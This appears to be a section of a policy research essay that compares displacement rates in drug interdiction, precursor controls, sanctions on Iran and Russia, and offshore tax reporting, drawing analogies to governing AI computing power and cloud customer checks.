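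Dell tested two other explanations. Soldiers sent to a PAN municipality might also have searched the towns next door, but the results barely changed after Dell excluded all neighbouring municipalities. If police along the new routes had simply become more alert, they should also have found more cocaine, which enters Mexico at other places and mostly travels by other roads, but they did not. Dell also ran the model 1,000 times with imaginary crackdowns in random places, and the real estimate was more than three standard deviations above the average of those runs. When Dell extended the period to include elections up to 2010, however, the link between new routes and the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant in the basic model.

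This is good evidence that crackdowns diverted drugs, but it gives no displacement rate. Suppose a crackdown closes a road that carried 100 tonnes a year, and seizures on the detour rise by 20 percent. If police always seize the same share of what passes, traffic on the detour has also risen by 20 percent. That is 60 tonnes if the detour already carried 300, for a displacement rate of 0.6, but 100 tonnes if it carried 500, for a rate of 1. Nobody knows how much each Mexican road carried, so Dell declines to estimate the share diverted.

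The model also shows when closing a road matters. Dell estimates that a PAN victory roughly tripled the cost of crossing a municipality. Doing the same on the 25 best-chosen stretches of road would raise traffickers' total costs by only 17 percent. Those stretches would not be the busiest ones, because traffickers can easily avoid a busy road that has another beside it. On about 15 percent of stretches, an obstacle would reduce traffickers' total costs by relieving congestion elsewhere. By the same logic, a regulator choosing which source of computing power to monitor should consider how costly the next-best source is, as well as how much training uses the first.

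### Patrols that follow the traffickers

Dell's crackdowns stay in one place, but real patrols move, as traffickers do. In *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) simulated traffickers and patrols on a map of Central America from 2001 to 2014. They wanted to explain why the zone that traffickers cross between South America and the United States had grown from 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017.

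The simulation has two competing trafficking organisations, many local transport groups and one interdiction force. A kilogram of cocaine costs $4,500 in Panama and gains $4.46 in value with every kilometre north, so its price roughly doubles over 1,000 kilometres. Long direct journeys are the most profitable because fewer intermediaries are paid, but they are the most exposed to patrols. Each month the force patrols the stretches where it expects the most success, and it gains capacity as it seizes more.

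The local groups learn from experience. In the standard version, a group estimates the risk on a stretch of route as:

perceived risk = (seizures so far + 2) ÷ (months so far + 2.5)

A group with no experience of a stretch of route estimates the risk of seizure there at 0.8. The estimate falls to 0.14 after a year without a seizure, or to 0.21 after a year with one seizure. The organisations follow a simpler rule. They open new stopping points if a month's losses exceed what they will tolerate, and drop the riskiest ones if losses are lower.

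These rules reproduced the main historical pattern, in which trafficking spread south from Guatemala and Honduras. Traffickers entering a new area sent large loads through one or two places, then split them among many small ones after the first seizures, which researchers call the cockroach effect. When Magliocca and colleagues removed the two organisations and left the local groups to decide alone, the simulated drugs never reached remote areas such as Darién in Panama. The local groups knew only about their immediate neighbours, so they had no reason to try an expensive detour. Long-distance displacement seems to need someone who can compare all the routes, and a large company can easily do that.

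Giving the interdiction force more capacity increased the volume of cocaine it seized. But it did not reduce the number of places traffickers used, and increasing capacity beyond the standard level did not significantly increase the total value of the cocaine seized. Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction has made trafficking as widespread as it is, and that more interdiction will spread traffickers further while drugs continue to move north.

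The first half of that conclusion has some support, since the simulated flows matched US government records fairly well in several regions. The simulation cannot test the second half, because the researchers took the total amount of cocaine entering Central America, which rises throughout the simulation, from the same records. Simulated traffickers therefore could not respond to heavy losses by shipping less, so the results show where cocaine travels but almost nothing about how much interdiction reduces the total shipped.

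### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

The ingredients of methamphetamine are a better target for government control than a plant that grows in several countries. Producers make the drug from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines, and manufacturing either one requires a complex, large-scale industrial process. In 1988, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the United States became the first major chemical-producing nation to adopt mandatory controls on such ingredients, known as precursors. Dealers had to keep records and report certain transactions, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could stop suspicious exports.

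In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

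The shortage did not last. The price was back to its original level within four months, but purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests took up to 18 months to return to near their earlier levels.

The displacement rate for an input control therefore depends on when it is measured. In the first weeks it was well below 1, because producers could not replace most of what they had lost, and a year and a half later it was close to 1. If consumption fell by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, users went without roughly four and a half months' worth of the drug, a reduction that a comparison of 1994 with 1998 would miss entirely.

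Dobkin and Nicosia credit the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market", in a passage that Shostack quotes in *It’s hard to change a market*. They doubt that governments could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more scattered. Advanced AI chips are more like ephedrine, because they also come from few suppliers. Delay also matters more in AI than in the drug trade. If the computing power behind leading systems doubles every six months, as Ansari estimates, a developer who needs 18 months to find another supply falls three doublings behind.

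Producers recovered partly by switching to forms of the chemical that the law did not cover. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) traces this process through four federal laws. The 1988 law covered bulk powder but not tablets. A 1993 law added ephedrine tablets. A 1996 law tightened the rules for larger sales of medicines but exempted blister packs, and in 2000 a fourth law lowered the size limit to 9 grams but kept the exemption. Each time, producers switched to a source that was still unregulated, and many eventually bought ordinary cold medicine in shops. The number of laboratories that police and the DEA seized rose every year after 1995 and reached 5,786 in 1998, according to a U.S. Senate hearing (1999). More searching may explain part of that rise, but producers do not seem to have been short of ingredients.

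### Identity checks at the pharmacy

Thirty-five American states restricted retail sales of these medicines between 2004 and 2006, and a federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006. Shops had to keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and limit how much each customer could buy. Most states also required buyers to show identification, and 24 required a logbook of purchasers. Of the drug controls in this section, these rules are the most similar to requiring cloud providers to check their customers, although capping purchases goes further than recording them.

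States adopted the laws at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had a law in a given month with states that did not yet have one. The laws reduced the number of laboratories police discovered by 36 percent, or about five a month in a typical state. Police may have become better at finding laboratories, since some departments visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks. If so, the true reduction was larger. The number of laboratories able to make between two and eight ounces at a time fell by 54 percent. The number in the largest size group fell by 22 percent, which was not statistically significant. Overall, production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter.

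Users seem to have been unaffected. The researchers found no significant change in the price of methamphetamine, in arrests, or in the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive, and purity, if anything, rose slightly. They infer that people obtained the drug from outside their state, and cite DEA evidence that imports from Mexico were growing. Law-enforcement officials quoted in The Washington Times (2007) put Mexico's share of the American supply at 80 percent or more.

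Claims that displacement was complete often start from this study, but its drug tests could have missed a moderate fall in consumption. According to the DEA, small and medium-sized domestic laboratories supplied only 35 percent of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004. If the laws cut these laboratories' output by a quarter to a third, they removed about a tenth of the national supply. Drug tests are poor at detecting a change of that size, because a user who takes half the usual dose still tests positive for almost as long.

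Prices are a better guide. If demand for methamphetamine is about as sensitive to price as demand for cocaine, a 10% shortage would raise the price by about 20%, or $10 on the average of $49 a gram. The estimated price changes ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89. But comparing states has a weakness similar to the problem in Bogotá. If traffickers sell across state lines, a shortage in one state also raises prices in others, so the comparison would reveal little of the increase. Nominal prices nationwide showed no clear jump either, though average purity fell sharply in late 2005. On balance, the evidence favours near-complete replacement but does not prove it.

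The laws would have done some good even if other sources had replaced all the lost production. Home laboratories leave toxic waste and catch fire, so moving production out of residential streets was partly benign displacement. *Drugs and Crime in the US* (D'Este, 2015), a preliminary paper on the same laws, reports a similar fall in laboratories and 8 to 16 percent less property and violent crime. In 1995, drug use fell sharply but crime did not, so this drop in crime is hard to explain unless the laboratories themselves were attracting crime.

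A regulator interested in information mainly lost coverage. If imports replaced everything the small laboratories stopped making, the share of supply that could have been traced through pharmacy logbooks fell from about 35 percent to about 25 percent. Most of the gap in coverage existed before the laws, because Mexican producers had never bought their ingredients in American pharmacies.

Imports were also vulnerable. The National Drug Intelligence Center, a US government agency, reported shortages from early 2007, followed by a recovery in 2008 as producers in both countries rebuilt their supply chains. But the purity of methamphetamine sold in the United States is now about where it stood before the 1995 shortage. Testimony to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) put it at over 90 percent.

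### Whether total supply ever falls

Evidence that traffickers changed routes shows only that the displacement rate is above zero. To argue that the rate is 1, critics of interdiction usually cite prices. Caulkins and Reuter consider it plausible that a cocaine seller in the United States was more than five times as likely to go to prison in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much after adjusting for purity and inflation. If enforcement were keeping much cocaine off the market, one would expect the price to have risen.

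That comparison omits what would have happened to prices without the extra enforcement. Dell cites an estimate by the economists Kuziemko and Levitt that a fifteenfold increase in imprisonment for drug offences between 1980 and 2000 made cocaine 5 to 15 percent more expensive than it would otherwise have been. If buyers respond to price as usually estimated, this made consumption 2.5 to 7.5 percent lower. This is a small effect for so many prison sentences, and it is easy to miss when prices are falling.

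Caulkins and Reuter help to reconcile the two findings by distinguishing the effect of some enforcement from the effect of adding more. Dealers charge for the risk of prison, so some enforcement keeps prices above those of a legal market. Once a mass market exists, however, additional enforcement seems to raise prices very little. They argue that a modest level of enforcement provides most of the benefit, and that governments are more likely to succeed in preventing a mass market than in shrinking one. They admit that this last claim is hard to test, because a market that never formed leaves no data.

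Besides the 1995 shutdown, two sudden shortages suggest that total supply can fall. One was a heroin shortage in Australia, which at least temporarily reduced some of the drug's harm. Dobkin and colleagues attribute the shortage to the Taliban's suppression of poppy growing in Afghanistan, while The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* credits law enforcement and Australia's unusual geography.

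The other case is recent and much larger. American deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023. They began to drop in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that a shortage of the drug explains a substantial part of the decline. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that fentanyl became scarcer and weaker. The University of Maryland, which led the study, says the most likely reason was that China had restricted the precursor chemicals.

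The argument that a fentanyl shortage reduced overdose deaths rests on timing and a comparison with Canada. Mentions of fentanyl shortages jumped in mid-2023, just as American deaths began to fall, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Canadian deaths began falling at around the same time, although Canada treats drug users very differently. Criminal groups in both countries get precursors from China, so a shared shortage would explain why deaths fell in both. The comparison makes it unlikely that an American treatment programme or police operation caused the whole decline. It does not rule out other shared causes, such as a shrinking number of people at high risk of an overdose, or directly connect the shortage to any particular Chinese measure.

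If the explanation is right, fentanyl is the best counterexample to total displacement. This is surprising, since Midgette and Reuter (2024) had argued that synthetic drugs are harder to control than plant-based ones, partly because producers can choose among so many substitute chemicals. But these substitutes may be of little help when most of them come from the same country and its government restricts several at once. By the end of 2024, deaths had been falling for about 18 months. The methamphetamine market of the 1990s had largely recovered after that long.

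## Trade sanctions on Iran and Russia

Shifts in trade caused by sanctions are easier to measure than shifts in drug trafficking, which researchers must infer from seizures and killings. Most trade in car parts or microchips is legal, and customs officers record it in both the exporting and importing countries, so economists can estimate how much of the trade lost to sanctions resumes by another route. Sanctions also resemble compute governance politically, because one group of governments restricts the companies under its jurisdiction while companies elsewhere remain free to make the sales instead.

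A sanctioned buyer has two main options. It can get the banned product through a trader in a third country, which economists call rerouting, or switch to a similar product made in a country that has not joined the sanctions, which they call substitution. The displacement rate counts both, but rerouting is worse for a government trying to keep technology from an enemy, because the enemy gets exactly the product it wanted.

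### How economists detect rerouting

Western governments banned many exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus then soared. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* argues that local demand cannot explain the increase and that the goods very probably went on to Russia, but it concedes that the evidence is circumstantial.

Mirror trade statistics provide stronger evidence. A shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. The import figure is usually slightly higher because it includes freight and insurance. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares the two sets of records for European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three belong to a customs union with Russia,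 and lorries from Europe can reach them through Russia. In 2021, recorded imports of certain engine parts came to 95 percent of recorded exports. In 2022 the figure was 17 percent, so most of the parts had apparently never left Russia. Across all goods, more than $2 billion of recorded exports a year were missing from the import records. The paper found no similar gap in Europe's trade with India, which does not border the customs union.

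Wars disrupt trade in many ways, so economists also compare sanctioned products with unsanctioned ones. A general boom in Kyrgyzstan, for example, would raise imports of both. Chupilkin and colleagues combine three comparisons: before and after the sanctions, exports to Russia's neighbours and to the rest of the world, and banned and permitted goods. They found that European exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by at least a quarter more than exports of other goods. They also checked whether exporters were relabelling banned products as similar legal ones, and concluded that this was not important overall.

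Governments could build something like mirror statistics for computing power by requiring chip sellers to report their deliveries and data-centre owners to report the chips they hold. A regulator could then look for chips that appear only in the sellers' reports.

### Iranian exporters and their new customers

In March 2008 the United States, the European Union, Canada and Australia restricted non-oil imports from Iran because of its nuclear programme. The measures made this trade more difficult without banning all of it. American importers, for example, needed special federal permission. *Sanctions and export deflection* (Haidar, 2017) uses Iranian customs records covering 1.81 million shipments by 35,953 exporters from January 2006 to June 2011.

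Haidar followed the firms that had been selling to the sanctioning countries. The displacement rate takes three steps:

1. Their monthly exports to the sanctioning countries fell from $0.58 billion to $0.17 billion, so $0.41 billion disappeared.
2. Their monthly exports to other countries rose from $0.05 billion to $0.32 billion, so $0.27 billion reappeared.
3. The displacement rate is 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.66.

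The average conceals a large difference between big and small firms:

| Exporters | Monthly fall in sanctioning countries | Monthly rise elsewhere | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $0.29 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.86 |
| Small | $0.12 billion | $0.02 billion | 0.16 |
| All | $0.41 billion | $0.27 billion | 0.66 |

Entering a new market has fixed costs, such as finding customers and learning local rules, and a large firm can spread them over more sales. Existing contacts also mattered, as firms that had already sold the same product in an open market increased their exports there by 65 percent. Standard goods such as copper were easier to redirect than goods like carpets, which need more marketing. Exporters favoured nearby countries and those that voted with Iran at the United Nations. Guerette expected displaced crime to appear nearby and in a familiar form, and Iranian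 trade seems to have followed the same pattern. On this evidence, a large AI company that already owns some clusters would find it much easier to leave the cloud than a start-up that has only rented.

The rate of 0.66 comes from comparing exports before and after the sanctions, so its accuracy depends on what would have happened without them. Monthly export growth also rose, from 0.7 to 2.6 percent, among Iranian firms that had never sold to the sanctioning countries. If the redirecting firms would have doubled their $0.05 billion of sales elsewhere anyway, only $0.22 billion of the increase was displacement, and the rate drops to 0.54. But if the recession that began later in 2008 caused part of the fall in Western purchases, the sanctions removed less trade than the calculation assumes, and the true rate is higher. Haidar answers that American imports from other countries recovered after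 the recession while those from Iran did not.

Some of the goods may also have reached their old customers through Dubai. Iranian firms that had cut their copper sales to the West sold far more to the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirates' re-exports of copper to the United States rose by 84 percent. Haidar's records track goods only to the first country they entered, so it is unclear whether this was the same copper.

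### Russian imports after February 2022

Russian companies are more like an AI developer that has lost access to a cloud than Iran's exporters are, because they needed new suppliers rather than new buyers. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) matched bans imposed by 35 countries to Russian customs records up to December 2023. The bans covered 36 percent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Imports of a product from a country that had banned its sale fell by an average of 55 percent compared with other imports, and the fall reached 72 percent by the end of 2023. Imports of the same products from ten countries on good terms with Russia, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, rose by 138 percent.

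Imports of sanctioned products from all countries combined fell by 27 percent. Egorov and colleagues conclude that new routes made up for about half the loss, since 27 is roughly half of 55. This is a shaky estimate of the displacement rate because the two percentages have different bases. Products that at least one country had banned made up 80 percent of pre-war imports, but only about 45 percent (36 ÷ 80) of the trade in those products came from countries that banned them. Losing 55 percent of that 45 percent would cut total imports of those products by about 25 percent if no trade was rerouted. Taken literally, the figures leave no room for displacement, although the same study documents a great deal of it. The likely explanation is that the estimates average percentage changes over thousands of product lines, large and small, so they can't be combined as if they were shares of total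 trade value.

Dollar figures avoid that difficulty but control less well for other factors. Russia's monthly imports from sanctioning countries fell from about $15 billion to just over $5 billion, while imports from other countries eventually rose from $12 billion to about $15 billion. That implies a rate of roughly 0.3 across both banned and permitted goods.

Estimates vary even more with which trade routes are counted. Chupilkin and colleagues compared March to December of 2022 and 2023 with the same months of 2017 to 2021, after adjusting for inflation. European exports to Russia fell by $65.2 billion, while those to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by $5.3 billion. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the study, also puts the amount offset at less than 10 percent. Adding American exports, and counting the growth in direct Chinese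 and Turkish sales to Russia, raises the offset rate to 0.43, with $30.4 billion gained for $70.9 billion lost. Some of that growth would have happened without sanctions. China's exports to the whole world were 12 percent above their earlier level, and removing growth at that pace lowers the rate to about 0.36.

In a companion study, *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) sorted Russian imports by trademark, because a company may design a phone in California and have it made in China. Direct sales of Western brands to Russia dropped by around 70 percent. For industrial goods and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), traders in neutral countries offset about a fifth of the loss in Western brands, and Russian buyers replaced another 20 to 40 percent of it with other brands.

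| What researchers counted | Fall in direct trade | What offset it | Implied displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European goods sent through three neighbours (Chupilkin and colleagues) | $65.2 billion | $5.3 billion | 0.08 |
| The same, with American goods and direct sales by China and Turkey | $70.9 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.43 |
| Western industrial and dual-use brands resold by neutral traders (Chupilkin and colleagues) | About 70% for all Western brands | A fifth of the loss | 0.2 |
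| The same, with a switch to other brands | As above | Two to three fifths of the loss | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Average sanctioned product, all sources (Egorov and colleagues) | 55% | Total fell by only 27% | About 0.5, with the problem described above |

Studies of the sanctions on Russia report figures as different as 0.08, which could support a claim that the sanctions allowed almost no evasion, and 0.6, which could support the opposite claim.

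The studies disagree about what replaced Western goods. Egorov and colleagues used the country of origin in customs records and found that rerouting accounted for almost all of the increase in imports from friendly countries. About two thirds of it was goods made in countries that had banned their sale. In the trademark study, switching to other brands mattered at least as much as rerouting. One probable reason for the difference is that an average across product lines gives a lot of weight to many small rerouted flows, while a dollar total gives more weight to the boom in Chinese lorries.

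### Goods for the battlefield

Russia did better at protecting the imports it needed most than the averages suggest. Chupilkin and colleagues found more than 450 product lines in which extra European exports to the three neighbours offset over half the fall in direct sales to Russia. For portable computers, the increase was larger than the fall.

Egorov and colleagues examined a list of components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified as important for Russian weapons. They found no significant decline in imports of these components and possibly an increase. The displacement rate could still be below 1, because the war also raised Russia's demand for them. If its weapons makers would otherwise have bought 50 percent more than before, flat imports mean that they went without a third of what they wanted. Most other research has to infer rerouting indirectly, including, according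 to Egorov and colleagues, the study of military goods by Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025). One common method assumes that the intermediary country does not make the product itself.

Sanctions did hurt the wider military supply chain. Companies that had held military contracts lost access to sanctioned products about as much as other companies did, and their sales fell by a similar amount. Russia seems to have prioritized a short list of parts and tolerated shortages elsewhere. A government that badly wanted one large training run could presumably reserve chips for it in the same way, even if most of its companies had none. AI chips have reached China despite American export controls.

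### The price of a detour

Rerouted goods cost more. Chupilkin and colleagues estimated that sanctions raised the price of Western brands by an extra 25 percent on average, based on comparing Western and neutral brands of the same product in the same month. Western brands still made up about 35 percent of Russian imports. So of every $100 Russia spent on imports, about $35 went on Western brands that would have cost $28 without the premium. The premium was higher for dual-use goods. Local monopolies don't seem to explain the premium, since the number of competing importers grew.

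A premium also makes a displacement rate measured in dollars overstate how many goods got through. Suppose a Russian factory used to buy 100 machines a year for $1 million each and now spends the same $100 million through a trader in Dubai who charges $1.25 million each. It gets 80 machines. The displacement rate is 1 in dollars but 0.8 in machines, so the trade statistics show complete replacement even though the factory gets fewer machines.

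For Iran, by contrast, measuring in money understates how much trade was redirected. Exporters cut their prices by about 7 percent when they moved to a new country, and in the first year they shipped 12 percent more of the redirected products. If all redirected goods sold at that discount, the rate of 0.66 by value would be about 0.71 by quantity. Haidar points out that Iranian firms could have sold to these customers before 2008, and would already have been doing so if it had been more profitable. The exporters therefore made less profit even on the trade they saved.

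Not every study finds a premium. Egorov and colleagues found no extra rise in the value per kilogram of sanctioned products, and suggest that Russian buyers may have switched to cheaper or poorer versions. That would also harm buyers, but it would not show up in price statistics. Russian firms that had relied on sanctioned imports did lose revenue, which fell by about 14 percent compared with other firms, and by more in science and technology. They had not recovered by the end of 2023, and government contracts did not make up for the loss.

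Some Western companies left Russia altogether, although the law did not require it. Imports of their brands fell more than imports of brands whose companies stayed, but neutral traders also handled a larger share of the remaining imports and charged more for them. Similarly, if cloud providers voluntarily adopted strict checks, resellers might rent their machines and pass on access to customers who wanted to stay anonymous.

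The premium also gives a rough figure for the displacement argument's premise about cost. If unmonitored computing power cost 25 percent more, avoiding a check on a $100 million training run would cost an extra $25 million. Few companies would pay that unless they expected to lose access once identified.

### Pressure on intermediaries and banks

Governments respond to rerouting by extending enforcement to transit routes. In February 2023 the European Union restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and in June it added industrial goods. From March, the gap between sanctioned and unsanctioned exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan began to narrow. The share of dual-use goods that vanished in transit fell relative to other products, but not to zero. Chupilkin and colleagues conclude that the rule made evasion more costly but did not end it.

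Some of this trade may simply have moved to other routes. Egorov and colleagues tracked all ten friendly countries and found that, at the end of 2023, their exports of sanctioned products to Russia were still more than three times what they would otherwise have been. Neither study followed individual shipments from one route to another, so the amount of trade that moved a second time is unknown. The first new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

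Banks were a more effective obstacle. Exporters of some products usually insist on a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank guarantees payment and a bank in the seller's country confirms it. Both banks must verify their customers, and regulators have imposed large fines on banks that breached sanctions. Among products that depend heavily on these letters, European exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by 21 percent more than exports of other goods, compared with 55 percent more among products that seldom need them. Traders may have chosen the second group partly for other reasons, but the difference suggests that identity checks by a private intermediary can discourage evasion when the intermediary risks heavy penalties. Cloud companies could also discourage evasion if they faced similar penalties.

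Secondary sanctions punish companies in third countries for dealing with the target. In December 2023 the United States threatened to use them against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. The customs data in these studies end that month, so none of the studies measures the threat's effect. The Moscow Times (2024) judged that pressure on intermediaries was making Russian imports slower and more expensive but would never fully stop them. Stopping them fully would take an embargo backed by military force, or at least import quotas on the third countries, and Western governments were prepared for neither.

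Reports from 2025 describe more sanctions evasion on some routes to Russia and less on another. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan were sending Russia more capacitors, ball bearings and other priority goods, according to The Odessa Journal's account of a study by the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a Washington organisation. The increase was limited to some of the goods on the priority list, according to The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade*. In the same year, evasion on one route through the South Caucasus almost stopped, according to The Caspian Post's *How Russia Uses the South Caucasus to Circumvent Sanctions*, which attributes much of the decline to Armenia's rapprochement with the United States. Georgia remained a main corridor.

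Trade falling on one route and rising on others in the same year is consistent with second-round displacement. But without the volumes on each route, it is impossible to tell whether the Central Asian traders were replacing Armenian ones or just serving a growing market. If the account of Armenia is right, its government helped close the route because it wanted something from Washington, and Washington would have to strike a separate bargain with each of the other countries.

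## Bank account reporting and offshore wealth

Unlike sanctions, which are meant to stop trade, cloud customer checks would mainly collect information. Their closest precedent is the campaign against offshore tax evasion, in which governments made banks identify foreign customers and report on them. Owning an account abroad is legal, but the owner usually has to declare the income at home. For decades, banks in tax havens such as Switzerland kept their customers' names from foreign governments. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that before the reforms, owners did not declare more than 90 percent of offshore financial wealth.

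A bank, like a cloud provider, is a private company that already knows much about its customers. Under these rules, it checks their identities at its own expense and reports the results to its government. It also competes with banks in countries that may not require this, so a customer who objects can go elsewhere. The rules are again meant to provide visibility, so they work if the Danish authorities learn that a Danish resident keeps an account in Zurich.

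### Treaties with one haven at a time

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened sanctions against tax havens that did not sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Almost a third of the treaties they signed that year were with other havens, which helped them reach 12 without conceding much.

The treaties were weak as well as incomplete, because a government could ask only about a specific taxpayer it already had well-documented reasons to suspect. The United States made 894 requests in five years under more than 80 treaties, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

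*The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) examined how depositors responded, using confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The data cover the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, quarter by quarter, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. Johannesen and Zucman compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent. Some of the money belonged to multinational companies, which had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as the paper assumes, they withdrew about 22 percent of their share. A general decline in the treaty havens' business is an unlikely explanation, because deposits between banks, which play no part in personal tax evasion, did not change.

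Little of the money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but their location changed. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met international standards, grew by 60 percent, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15 percent. Each treaty a country signed with one haven increased deposits from that country by an average of 1.2 percent in havens that had no treaty with it, but did not increase them in havens that already had one. In one case, secret recordings captured the wealth manager of one of France's richest people proposing to move $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

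Johannesen and Zucman do not calculate a displacement rate, but their estimates imply one. Suppose French residents have €100 offshore, of which €10 is in a haven that now signs a treaty. In the version of the model that weights treaties by the deposits they cover:

1. The treaty removes about 14 percent of the €10, or €1.40.
2. It adds about 1.2 percent to the €90 in other havens, or €1.10.
3. The displacement rate is 1.10 ÷ 1.40, or about 0.8.

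The margin of error runs from no displacement to well over full replacement, though the stable total makes a high rate more believable.

Most evaders did not move their money, probably because a treaty so rarely led to a request for information. They did not start declaring it either. EU residents with Swiss accounts voluntarily declared only 10 to 20 percent of their interest income, and the share grew no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland. Displacement was therefore a smaller problem for tax authorities than the accounts that stayed within reach of a treaty and still went mostly undetected.

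### Automatic reporting

The G20 replaced requests with routine reporting. It endorsed the idea in 2013, and in 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). A bank in a participating country must work out where each customer is resident for tax and, if the customer is a shell company, who controls it. Once a year the bank reports balances and income to its own government, which forwards them to the customer's home country without waiting for a request. Banks in the first group of countries began collecting the data in January 2016, and 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025.

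The United States, the world's largest financial centre, did not join the Common Reporting Standard. It requires foreign banks to report on American customers under its own law, but gives other governments much less information in return.

*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) used later BIS data, covering deposits by residents of EU and OECD countries from the end of 2014 to September 2017. It compared six havens with other countries before and after each haven passed its CRS law. Deposits in the havens fell by 11.9 percent, or about $46 billion (11.5 percent in the published article, Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020). Deposits by residents of non-EU countries, whom an earlier European scheme for taxing savings had not covered, fell by 27.9 percent.

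Casi and colleagues then looked for places that had gained deposits:

| Location of deposits | Joined the CRS? | Estimated change | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | +10.9% | 5.6 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | +6.0% | 5.6 |
| Luxembourg | Yes | +0.5% | 5.3 |
| Switzerland | Yes | −8.0% | 5.4 |
| Hong Kong | Yes | −8.2% | 5.3 |
| Guernsey | Yes | −13.7% | 5.4 |

The American increase is about $60 billion. Dividing that by the $46 billion that left the havens gives a displacement rate of 1.3, which is unreliable because the $46 billion covers only six havens and the margin of error on the $60 billion runs from roughly zero to $120 billion. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates in December 2015 for the first time in almost a decade, just before banks began collecting CRS data, which gave foreigners another reason to hold money in American banks. And the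 United Kingdom, which did join the CRS, had an increase statistically indistinguishable from the American one. Some money probably moved to the United States, but these data cannot show how much.

The contrast between the CRS and the treaties is more reliable. After 2009 an evader could choose among dozens of havens without a treaty, and money leaving one haven increased deposits in others. After the CRS, deposits fell across the six havens as a group, and none of the five participating centres in the table had a statistically significant increase. As more countries joined, moving money between them became less useful. Other researchers also found declines, and *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) puts the range across studies at 12 to 35 percent. A summary by the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris,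 describes one study in which automatic exchange reduced haven deposits by 25 percent on average, while exchange on request was much less effective.

Joining the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) did not guarantee enforcement. Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Information*, found that transfers from havens back to Norway rose after the CRS took effect. According to Parrinello's account of their research, the increase reached 73 percent for havens that enforced the standard strictly, while transfers from havens that enforced it weakly did not rise. A country can therefore join an agreement and still attract people who want to avoid it.

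### From bank accounts to houses

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) covers bank deposits, shares, bonds and some insurance products, but not property, and adding members did not change that. An evader could close an account in Jersey and buy a flat in London through a shell company, and no bank would report the flat.

Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth*, studied property purchases by foreign companies in England and Wales, about 90 percent of which involve companies registered in tax havens. The Land Registry records the company's name but not the person behind it, so they used the Panama Papers and other leaks to identify the havens used most by residents of countries in the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Purchases from those havens had followed the same trend as purchases from other havens for 14 years, but the two diverged sharply once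 countries committed to the CRS.

The leaks also identified the owners behind almost 4 percent of the purchases. Owners from CRS countries bought significantly more than other owners after the change, which supports the main result. A large share of them lived in Britain, so some of the apparent foreign investment was British money returning to the country.

Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimated that the CRS pushed £16 billion to £19 billion into property in England and Wales between 2013 and 2016. Extrapolating worldwide, they concluded that 24 to 27 percent of the money leaving havens went into property. *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2025), a later version of the study, again finds a shift from financial assets to property. Parrinello reports newer figures, in which UK property alone received about $45 billion, or 9 percent of the money that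 left havens.

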